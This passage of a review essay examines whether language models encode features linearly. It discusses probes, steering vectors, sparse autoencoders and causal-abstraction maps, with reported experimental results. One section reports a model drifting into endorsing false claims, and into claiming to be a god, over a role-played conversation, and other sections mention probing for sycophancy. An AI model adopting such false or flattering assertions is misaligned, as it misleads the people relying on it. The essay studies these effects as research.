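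They also fitted a curve to the probabilities that the model gives without any intervention, and scored each path by the total distance between its outputs and that curve. Lower scores mean more natural outputs.

| Concept | Path along the curve | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path scored 2.8 times as high. A test in the other direction gave a similar result. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, and those activations followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did.

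The researchers devised the score themselves, and it rewards what their method aims for, staying close to natural outputs. Both paths also start and finish at the same activations, so the curve helps someone who wants to stop partway, but not someone who only wants to turn "Monday" into "Thursday" and knows where "Thursday" lies. The method also needs a concept whose values have a known order, such as days or ages, so it doesn't apply to "French". Within those limits, the result is evidence against straight-line writing but not against linear storage, because the curve itself can lie in a linear subspace, as the circle does.

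### Position stored as size

A stronger counterexample comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep a single running state, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks learned to represent each token by the same direction wherever it appeared, and its position by the length of the vector.

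Suppose that token A has direction (1, 0) and token B has direction (0, 1), and that the network multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence ABB then gives

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.11).

To read the sequence back, the network takes the largest number, which identifies A, and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0, 0.11), which identifies B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) then leaves (0, 0.01), which identifies B again. Csordás and colleagues compare the process to peeling an onion.

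No linear probe can recover the third token in this example. The two numbers always add up to 1.11, so any weighted sum of them depends only on the first. Across the eight possible sequences, the first number takes the values 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.11, 1, 1.01, 1.1 and 1.11. In that order, the third token alternates between B and A, so no single cut-off separates the Bs from the As.

If "B in third place" counts as a feature with the vector (0, 0.01), the network stores its features purely by addition, but a linear probe cannot read them. Olah's scaling requirement also fails, because lengthening B's vector moves B to an earlier place instead of making it stronger.

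To test which encoding the trained networks used, Csordás and colleagues changed a token in the stored sequence in one of three ways. They replaced a linear subspace assigned to one position, replaced the subspaces assigned to pairs of neighbouring tokens, or added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives, for each state size, the percentage of edits after which the network repeated the intended sequence.

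| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled token vectors | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

All the networks learned the task, getting at least 95% of sequences exactly right, so a failure to learn does not explain the zeros. A weak search for subspaces does not explain them either, because the search succeeded on small networks that did not receive their own previous output as input and so could not use the peeling process. The evidence for the onion is that in the small networks scaled vectors work and linear edits fail. The bottom row is weaker evidence by itself, because scaled vectors also work in the large networks, which do have linear subspaces.

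Size probably explains the difference. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, and a state of 64 numbers can't give each its own dimension. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models have a similar shortage of dimensions, since they track far more features than they have dimensions, but they did not test any. They also note that an onion suits only a memory that the network reads back in a fixed order. Their result refutes the claim that all neural networks encode every feature linearly, but leaves open whether large language models do.

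A wider definition may cover other encodings of position. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* proposes that networks give a vector to each item and a vector to each position, and encode the combination by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. The activation is a linear transformation of the sum of these products over all the items. In recurrent networks with 256 units that copied or reversed six tokens, this formula accounted for an average of 94% of the variation in the final state. When the researchers substituted states built from the formula, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For three large language models reading sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula accounted for over 60% of the variation. The formula guarantees a linear reading only if the position vectors are linearly independent, and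 in an onion they are not, because they are all multiples of one another.

### How often two terms occur together

The sources so far show that some features are linear and others are not, but they don't explain why. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training data. They studied 24 factual relations, such as the one that links Miles Davis to the trumpet, in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and in two sizes of OLMo, a model whose training data is public.

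Here "linear" means something different from having a direction. For each relation, they tested whether a single matrix W and vector b could turn the activation s for the subject ("Miles Davis") into the activation o from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"):

o ≈ W · s + b.

They estimated W and b from eight examples by averaging how the model's computation responds to small changes in s. They then used the estimate to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example "guitar" instead of "trumpet", and scored it by the proportion of edits that worked.

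In OLMo, the score correlated strongly (0.82) with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training text, and less with how often the subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) appeared at all. Scores generally exceeded 0.9 once the average number of joint appearances passed a threshold, which was about 1,000 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. This held whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training.

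Models mostly recalled facts more accurately when they represented the relation more linearly, but there were exceptions. Given a few examples, the larger OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the linear edit worked only 44% of the time. Stars appeared with their constellations only 21 times on average in the training data. The model must retrieve many of those facts in a way that the matrix does not capture, and Merullo and colleagues don't know how.

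The frequency thresholds come from only three models, and some relations below them were also linear. The correlation also can't establish that frequency causes linearity. Testing that would require training models on data with altered frequencies.

### Directions that flip during a conversation

Even a feature that passes the formation test may pass it only on the kind of text used in the test. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on isolated questions and then applied them after long conversations. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They supplied each possible answer and fitted a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. For each question, they subtracted the probe's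 score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual one. Their measure, the margin, is the sum of these differences over all the questions. A negative margin means that the probe tends to score non-factual answers higher than factual ones.

In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two inverted answers. The margin for basic science questions became negative, and so did the margin for a similar ethics probe. The probes may have learned only to detect which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out for factuality, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new probe had to pick out the factual answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it.

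They then replayed two conversations to the model. One was about whether it was conscious. In the other, the model's side of the script praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by claiming to be a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic went from positive to negative, so the probe now tended to place false answers on the factual side. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86% to 36% on questions about its consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

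The change seems to follow the role the model is playing. When two copies argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. After science-fiction stories, which the model had no reason to treat as its own views, the readings moved much less. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker version of the flip, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

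The label "factual" may fail because this model represents what its current role would assert, much as "black" failed because the Othello model represented stones relative to the player about to move. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role-play, but they did not fit a probe with labels for what the role would assert. They also studied few conversations and did not show that the model uses the factuality direction when it answers.

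Steering was also unreliable. A direction found using activations from just before the answer pushed the model towards "yes" when no conversation came first. After the conversation about chakras, steering with the same direction made the model more likely to answer "no", but after the conversation about consciousness it still pushed the model towards "yes". A researcher who had tested the direction only on the consciousness conversation would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to use in long chats.

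### The gap between layers

Park and colleagues' theorem covers the last layer, as does an argument by Jiang and colleagues that softmax and the usual training objective encourage linear structure. But Lee and colleagues point out that experiments find the clearest linearity in the middle layers. Probing and steering for sentiment work best there and get worse towards the last layer. Readings of place and time stop improving about halfway through the network. In a test of six features, including refusal and sycophancy, both probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

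The pattern has exceptions. In the Othello model, accuracy for "mine" and "yours" stays above 99% from the sixth layer to the last. Alain and Bengio's image classifiers are another, but their last layer had to separate the same categories that the probes looked for. Still, several of the non-linear encodings in Lee and colleagues' survey, including the number spirals, come from the last layer, where the theory gives reason to expect linearity.

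These findings are consistent with the theorem, which does not compare layers. Skean and colleagues have proposed reasons why middle layers give better representations in general, but Lee and colleagues consider it an open question why those representations are also more linear.

The evidence therefore supports many local claims, such as that the Othello model linearly encodes the ownership of stones on games like those in the test, but gives little reason to extend them to another feature, layer or kind of text. The universal claim is false for small GRUs. For large language models, it is consistent with the circular representation of weekdays only under Olah's broader definition. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds are the closest thing to a rule for predicting linearity, but they apply only to factual relations and require counts from the training data. For most features, nobody can yet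 predict whether the encoding will be linear.

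## Why do researchers assume linearity before it has been shown?

Many researchers choose their methods as if they could predict which features a network will encode linearly, although nobody can yet do this. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers and sorted about a tenth of them by how each paper used the term "linear representation hypothesis". Of the sorted papers, 38 used the term to justify a linear method and 20 reported supporting examples, counterexamples or other tests; two did both. The ratio is only a rough guide because they sorted so few of the papers, and the counts leave out earlier researchers who used linear tools without using the term.

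Lee and colleagues see a good reason to assume linearity, since science accumulates when researchers build on earlier results. But they warn that citing a result about a different feature or layer, such as Park and colleagues' theorem about the last layer, can create the illusion that theory supports the choice of method.

Researchers who call linearity a "working assumption" without testing it in their own setting may have at least three different reasons. Some bet that it is true and plan to keep applying it until it fails. Others think it is wrong in detail but close enough for their purpose. Still others use a linear probe to limit what the probe itself can learn, and have no view on whether the network's representations are linear.

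### A bet to push until it breaks

Chris Olah of Anthropic defended working from the hypothesis before it has been shown to be true in a November 2024 interview, which forms the last part of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He asked whether it is dangerous to invest so much in a hypothesis that nobody knows to be true, and answered that researchers learn a lot by taking a hypothesis seriously and pushing it as far as it will go, even if it turns out to be wrong. He compared this to what Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, called normal science, in which researchers take a shared framework for granted and work out its consequences until they meet enough problems that it can't solve.

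Olah also thought that commitment has a practical use. Most scientific hypotheses fail, which makes it hard to keep up morale, so it helps if some people are almost irrationally dedicated to theirs. If a hypothesis still fails, everyone else at least knows that somebody tried hard to make it work. This argument works best when different groups pursue different hypotheses. If nearly everyone assumes linearity, few people are left to find out what a rival hypothesis could explain.

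Besides betting on the hypothesis, Olah makes empirical claims about it. In the same interview, he said that everything he had seen so far was consistent with it. He said that one can write down weights for a network without linear representations, but that every "natural" network he had seen had them. He thought reports of non-linear representations in very small models were still unresolved. He therefore treats the hypothesis as both a working assumption and an empirical claim. Evidence against linearity in large models would count against his empirical claims, but it would not show that the bet had been a mistake, because he values the bet partly for what researchers would learn by losing it.

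Olah's main example of a productive false theory, which he credited to his colleague Tom Henighan, a former physicist, is the caloric theory. Physicists once thought heat was a fluid that flows from hot objects to cold ones. Olah said that this theory is very hard to refute by experiment, and that the people who developed the original combustion engines believed in it.

The history partly supports him. Steam engines were running before the caloric theory took shape, so their invention didn't depend on it. But in 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine while treating heat as a fluid that can't be created or destroyed. He concluded that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works, and physicists still accept this. His account of the heat was wrong. An engine that takes in 100 units of heat and does 5 units of work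 gives off 95 units at its cold end, not the 100 that the caloric theory predicts. Early engines turned so little of their heat into work that the difference was easy to miss.

A false theory can lead to correct and useful results, but Olah's example doesn't show that linearity will do so if it is false. Olah picked a false theory that happened to be useful, and other false theories have only wasted people's time. Engine builders could also check their work without relying on their theory of heat, because they could see whether an engine pumped water out of the mine. Researchers who steer a model can similarly check the result by reading its output, but those who use a linear tool to find out what a model represents have no such independent way to check the answer.

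If caloric was as hard to refute as Olah says, the example also shows how researchers can keep a bet going too long. An engineer who never measured the heat at the cold end would not have noticed the missing 5 units. Olah has said that he would lose his bet if addition or scaling failed, but researchers who use linear tools without testing the assumption are unlikely to find such failures.

### A simplification that is good enough

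A researcher can also use linearity while believing that it fails in places. She then asks whether the error matters for her purpose. Olah came close to this attitude in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, where he wrote that imperfect theories and frames can still be productive. He was discussing how to define a linear representation, and was not confident that any of his definitions would last. He recommended Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a book on how definitions in mathematics evolve.

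Simplifications are attractive partly because people can reason with them. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) point out in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that simple structure, such as linear separability, can help researchers build approximate intuitions about a highly non-linear network.

A simplification is easiest to justify when someone has measured its error and found it small. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time and a small neural network 97.3%, so a researcher who only needs the labels loses almost no accuracy by using the linear probe.

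The loss of accuracy was larger when the probes predicted which other word each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, which extends the weighted sum to pairs of words, reached 89.0%, while neural networks with one and two hidden layers reached 92.3% and 93.9%. Whether a gap of three to five percentage points matters depends on what the predictions are for.

Even within one model, linearity can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. A researcher can ignore the fact that the model represents weekdays in a circle when detecting mentions of Tuesday, but not when editing the model's calendar arithmetic. The researcher has to defend this kind of working assumption separately for each use by stating how large the error is and why it is tolerable.

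### A limit on the tool

Some researchers keep a probe linear to limit what the probe itself can learn, without assuming anything about how the network encodes information. If an activation preserves everything about the text, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, including tasks the network has not learned.

Neuroscientists sometimes call this problem "decoding from the retina", as Ivanova and colleagues explain. A good enough decoder might recognise objects from the signals in a retina, but that would not mean the retina recognises objects. The same problem arises in a network where each layer computes its activations only from those of the layer before. No layer can then add information about the input, so an unlimited probe can read at layer 1 anything it can read at layer 20. Its success at layer 20 therefore does not show what the layers in between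 have done.

In 2019, Hewitt and Manning looked for grammatical structure in a language model's activations. In "the cat chased a mouse", the words "cat" and "mouse" both depend on "chased", and "the" depends on "cat". Linking each word to the one it depends on gives a tree, in which "mouse" is two steps from "cat" and three from "the". Their probe learned a linear transformation of the activations that made the distances between the words' vectors match the distances in the tree.

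According to Lee and colleagues, Hewitt and Manning kept the transformation linear so that the probe could not learn to parse sentences itself. If such a limited probe recovers a sentence's parse tree, the activations should already contain most of that structure. White and colleagues later built a non-linear version of the probe and recovered grammatical structure more accurately in several languages. This doesn't contradict Hewitt and Manning, who restricted their probe to linear transformations but didn't claim that networks encode grammar only linearly.

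### Measuring what a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang devised a control task to check how well such a restriction works. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, with the same overall frequencies as the real ones. "Cat" might become an adverb, for example, and would then be an adverb in every sentence. Because the labels follow no rule, a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

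The table gives their results for parts of speech, in percent for the two accuracies and in percentage points for selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units did about as well as the one with a single layer, scoring 97.3% on the real labels and 93.2% on the random ones.

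The first two probes in the table are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with a hidden layer memorises arbitrary labels much more easily. Its extra 0.1 points may come from memorisation and not from any non-linear encoding in ELMo. In predicting which word each word depends on, the network with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version of the task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Its lead over the bilinear probe could therefore reflect either a non-linear encoding or memorisation.

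These results support limiting a probe's capacity, and making the probe linear is just one way to do that. The ordinary linear probe still got 71.2% of the random labels right, so linearity doesn't prevent memorising. Shrinking the non-linear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made it nearly four times as selective and reduced its accuracy by only 0.1 points. The linear probe also became more selective when it had to compress each activation into 10 numbers before choosing a label.

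Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, and in particular on how easily the activations reveal which word is present. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the part-of-speech control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one.

Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers fits this explanation. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. If so, the difference in selectivity comes from the layers, because both were tested with a linear probe.

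A researcher can also use a more flexible probe and measure how much effort it needs to learn the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Voita and Titov, measures how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose that probes reach 97% accuracy on two layers but need far fewer examples on one of them. That layer gives the shorter description, which is evidence that its activations make the labels easier to learn. Voita and Titov applied the method to the large network with two hidden layers, despite its low selectivity, and report that they did not have to tune it. So a researcher who only wants to separate the probe's contribution from the model's has an alternative to assuming linearity.

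### Reading as the next stage would

Neuroscientists also argue for linear decoders on the basis of what information the rest of the brain can use. Ivanova and colleagues report that many neuroscientists regard a weighted sum as the most faithful model of how one brain region reads another. If a linear decoder can extract a feature, the next region probably can too, whereas a feature that only an elaborate decoder can extract may be present but of no use to the brain.

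The argument partly applies to language models, where a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly stored feature, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out.

Ivanova and colleagues object, however, that dendrites, the branches through which a biological neuron receives its inputs, perform many non-linear computations, and that the vast majority of layer-to-layer steps in language models are also non-linear. The next stage of processing can therefore use features that a linear probe misses.

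One non-linear layer can be enough to compute a feature that a linear probe misses, as the colour of a stone in Othello shows. Let o be 1 if the stone is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The stone is black when o and t are equal. Suppose the next layer has one neuron that computes o + t and another that computes −o − t, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Their outputs add up to 2 for a black stone and 0 for a white one. So if the activation encodes both ownership and whose turn it is, the next layer can compute colour, even though a linear probe for colour fails on that activation.

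One response is to give the probe the same architecture as the model, so that it can extract any information the model can. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) discusses this proposal and gives an extreme example. Developers sometimes train a language model to write captions from the output of a fixed image encoder. The language model could be called a probe of the encoder, but it is obviously learning much of the captioning task itself. Linear probes were meant to avoid this problem, and it returns when a probe is as powerful as the model's later layers.

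The readout argument is therefore more useful when a linear probe succeeds than when it fails, because a failure doesn't show that the feature is unusable. A success shows that the next layer could pick up the feature easily, but not that the model uses it. Some researchers have speculated that simpler probes are more likely to find features that matter to the model's behaviour, but Ivanova and colleagues noted that nobody had shown this systematically.

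### When any network matches any algorithm

Probes can learn a task themselves. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the same problem arises with the alternative of editing the network's activations and watching what happens to its output. They study causal abstraction, in which researchers intervene on both a network and a simpler algorithm to test whether the network works like the algorithm.

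One of their tasks is to complete sentences about two people. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step. It determines whether the giver is the person named first or the person named second, and then outputs the other name. A researcher tests whether a network works this way as follows:

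1. She chooses an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, and reserves some of those numbers for the giver's position.
2. She runs the network on the sentence about Juana and Kristi, where the second person gives, and on another sentence where the first person gives.
3. She replaces the reserved numbers from the first run with those from the second, and applies the inverse of the map to get back an activation.
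4. She lets the network finish from there and compares its answer with the algorithm's. With its intermediate step changed to "first person", the algorithm now outputs "Kristi".

The score is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, but researchers usually make it linear, as Geiger and colleagues did with their rotations, and often cite the linear representation hypothesis as the reason.

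Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves the task matches every network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
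- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the result holds because a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each activation comes from only one input, so the map can identify the sentence from the activation and look up the giver. After the swap, the map must return an activation that makes the network output "Kristi", and the conditions guarantee that one exists. The network never needs to have computed who the giver is, so a perfect match is no evidence for this algorithm over any other that solves the task.

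The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it in practice. It also does not cover networks that fail at the task. Sutter and colleagues addressed both points with experiments on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. They trained neural networks to serve as maps that make the swaps work, then tested each one on examples it had not seen.

An eight-layer map matched the largest model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training, when the model's weights were random. The model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps. Maps could also match the two smallest models to the algorithm, although those models never learned the task and the match was less accurate after training than before.

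They obtained a similar result with a small network and a different task. The network receives four items and has to answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and no otherwise. When the network's weights were random, the most complex map still scored over 80% on this yes-or-no task.

Some practical results fall short of the theorem. For an algorithm whose intermediate step copies the first item, every kind of map scored about 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small. In the task about givers, a trained map failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data, which suggests that it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading the giver's position.

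The maps therefore need some restriction. Without one, a researcher could get the same match from random weights, so a match is not evidence about the network. This is the best argument for treating linearity as a limit on the tool, and the linear maps did give more plausible results in these experiments. They came close to a perfect match only when the largest Pythia model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues write that this might incline one to support the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot formally justify the intuition.

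The need for a restriction doesn't show that linearity is the right one. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too. Non-linear maps with only one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training, so they too can distinguish a trained model from a random one. A stricter restriction than linearity is to assign each of the algorithm's variables to its own set of neurons. If the need for a restriction were evidence that networks satisfy it, it would support this stricter one at least as well, yet these maps generally matched the small trained network worst.

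The choice also changes what researchers conclude about a network. In the small network trained to compare pairs, linear maps could follow the algorithm's intermediate steps through the first two layers but did much worse at the third. Non-linear maps did almost perfectly at all three. The third layer may hold the same information in a non-linear form, which researchers could miss if they allow only linear maps. But the non-linear map may instead have computed the answer itself, and researchers who allow any map can't tell which happened. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

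They recommend deciding case by case. If there is reason to believe the features are linear, they consider linear maps a sensible choice. Otherwise, a researcher has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this. To find out which case applies, they suggest comparing several kinds of map, including nonlinear ones, on the same network.

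## Does the success of linear tools show that the claim is true?

A common argument for the hypothesis is that linear tools work on many models and many features. Sutter and colleagues make a cautious version of it when they remark that linear maps gave plausible results, which might incline one to believe the hypothesis. Besides the Othello board, sentiment, place and time, Lee and colleagues list political leaning in LLaMA-2, Mistral and Vicuna, hierarchies of categories in Llama 3, and hallucination, persuasion and sycophancy in Qwen 2.5. Different groups found these with different methods. Any one tool might succeed by accident, but it would be strange if probes, steering vectors and dictionaries all worked on networks that encode nothing linearly.

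How much a tool's success supports the claim depends on how likely that success would have been if the claim were false. Suppose a tool succeeds 95% of the time on linear features. If it succeeds only 5% of the time on other features, one success multiplies the odds that a feature is linear by 19. If it succeeds 90% of the time on other features, the odds barely change. The argument from success therefore has to be checked separately for each tool. Even where it holds, it covers only the features researchers have tried, which, as Smith pointed out, may not be typical.

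### How many labellings a probe can fit

A linear probe can fit its training data perfectly whatever the network encodes. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a count of the labellings that a linear classifier can reproduce. When points in a plane each have one of two labels and no three points lie on one line, a straight line can separate the labels in all 8 labellings of three points and in 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give each pair of opposite corners its own label.

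The count follows from adding points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both if some separating line can pass through the new point, because a slight shift of the line then puts the point on either side. For the fourth point, this holds for 6 of the 8 labellings, and 8 + 6 = 14. For N points in n dimensions and a probe with a bias term, the same reasoning gives

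2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, n)]

separable labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The points must be in general position, which means that no n + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane (a line when n is 2).

With activations of 4,096 numbers, a probe can perfectly separate any labelling of up to 4,097 texts, and exactly half of all labellings of 8,194. The change is abrupt. At 8,000 texts about 98% of labellings are separable, and at 8,400 only about 1%. A researcher could label 4,000 texts by tossing a coin and still train a probe that gets every one right. Perfect accuracy on so few training texts is therefore no evidence of linearity. (Real activations may lie close to a smaller subspace, in which case the thresholds are lower.)

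On new texts, however, a probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss is right only about half the time. If a probe is 99% accurate on texts it was not trained on, the activation carries information about the label that a weighted sum can extract. High accuracy on a large sample of new texts therefore comes close to establishing the formation claim.

A probe's accuracy alone does not show whether the network learned the feature. Control labels like Hewitt and Liang's measure how accurate a probe can become just by memorising a label for each word. Running the same probe on a network with random weights measures how accurate the probe can be when the network is untrained.

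A probe's accuracy after training on a small set of examples is evidence of how prominent a feature is. Suppose that two groups of texts differ along one direction, that activations also vary randomly in each of 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the probe uses the difference between the group averages. If the groups are 2 standard deviations apart, the best possible classifier is right 84% of the time, but a probe fitted to 100 texts is right only about 56% of the time. If they are 8 standard deviations apart, a probe fitted to 100 texts is right about 98% of the time. High accuracy from few examples thus suggests that the feature is large relative to other variation in the activations, although later layers may still not use it.

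### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Sparse autoencoders use no labels, so they can't memorise the researcher's categories. Researchers usually judge them by how accurately they reconstruct activations and how well a short description predicts when each dictionary entry, or latent, is active. Both measures can be high even for an untrained network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and others had random embeddings too. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model new random noise for every token, so a token never had the same vector twice.

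The researchers scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. They gave Llama 3.1 70B passages that activated a latent and had it describe what the passages had in common. They then gave it passages with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest Pythia, the scores from the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of reconstruction were also similar for the trained and random networks in many settings.

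This does not mean that the dictionaries found linear structure where there was none. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the input. Suppose the token embeddings are already sums of a few feature directions. Multiplying such a sum by a random matrix W gives

W(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂) = x₁(Ww₁) + x₂(Ww₂),

which has the same strengths and new directions. The additive formula survives without any training. In small experiments, random non-linear layers also seemed to preserve sparse structure or even add to it, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result. Either way, a clear description of a latent is poor evidence that the network learned to compute what the description names.

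The latents differed in a way that the scores did not capture. In random networks, they tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that separated trained networks from random ones more clearly. Description scores did so for single-layer transformers, and dictionaries recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that chess is different because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, whereas most concepts in language appear in few texts. They conclude that average scores are insufficient evidence, but they do not deny that dictionaries can find learned features.

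### Random dictionaries on trained networks

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the network unchanged and restricted the dictionary. It first tested dictionaries on artificial data constructed so that the hypothesis was true. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a weighted sum of about 20 directions, drawn from 3,200. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the true directions, and one of these found only 3. The fourth type found 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variation. The best found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

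So a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. The same experiment also weakens some evidence against the hypothesis, because the network may linearly encode a feature that the dictionary misses.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at or kept near random values. The version that came closest to normal dictionaries, called soft-frozen, let each direction move only slightly from its random starting point. It scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for normal dictionaries. In a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken in Paris, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal dictionaries.

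The directions could move more than "slightly", however. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a target at right angles to the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen dictionaries could learn a good deal. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and, in one type of autoencoder, the explained variation fell from 85% to 58%. The accuracy of the best single latent at detecting concepts such as sentiment hardly changed. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of random directions will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of the dictionaries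 themselves.

Practical usefulness is a separate test, and clear descriptions predict it only weakly. Across 90 sparse autoencoders trained on three models, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a rank correlation of about 0.3 between how well descriptions fitted an autoencoder's latents and how well those latents steered the model. *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, reports that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports instead that they can outperform simple baselines. This dispute can't settle whether features are linear, because one of the best detectors in the benchmark, the difference between average activations, is also a linear tool.

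### Steering without the concept's direction

Steering a network with a small change to its activations reveals little about how it encodes a feature, even though changing the activation and seeing the output change seems to provide stronger evidence. Almost any smooth function is close to linear over a short enough distance, so some small change to the activation will produce the desired change in the output even if the encoding is curved. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, point out that the hypothesis makes a stronger prediction, that the same direction works everywhere. A vector's success supports that prediction only if the vector also works in contexts unlike those it came from.

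A vector may also correct a model's answers without improving its reasoning. If a model keeps saying "yes" to questions whose answer is "no", a vector that makes "no" more likely on every question will fix those errors. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests for this by applying the vector to rules that the model already handles well, and finds that steering often imposes such a general bias.

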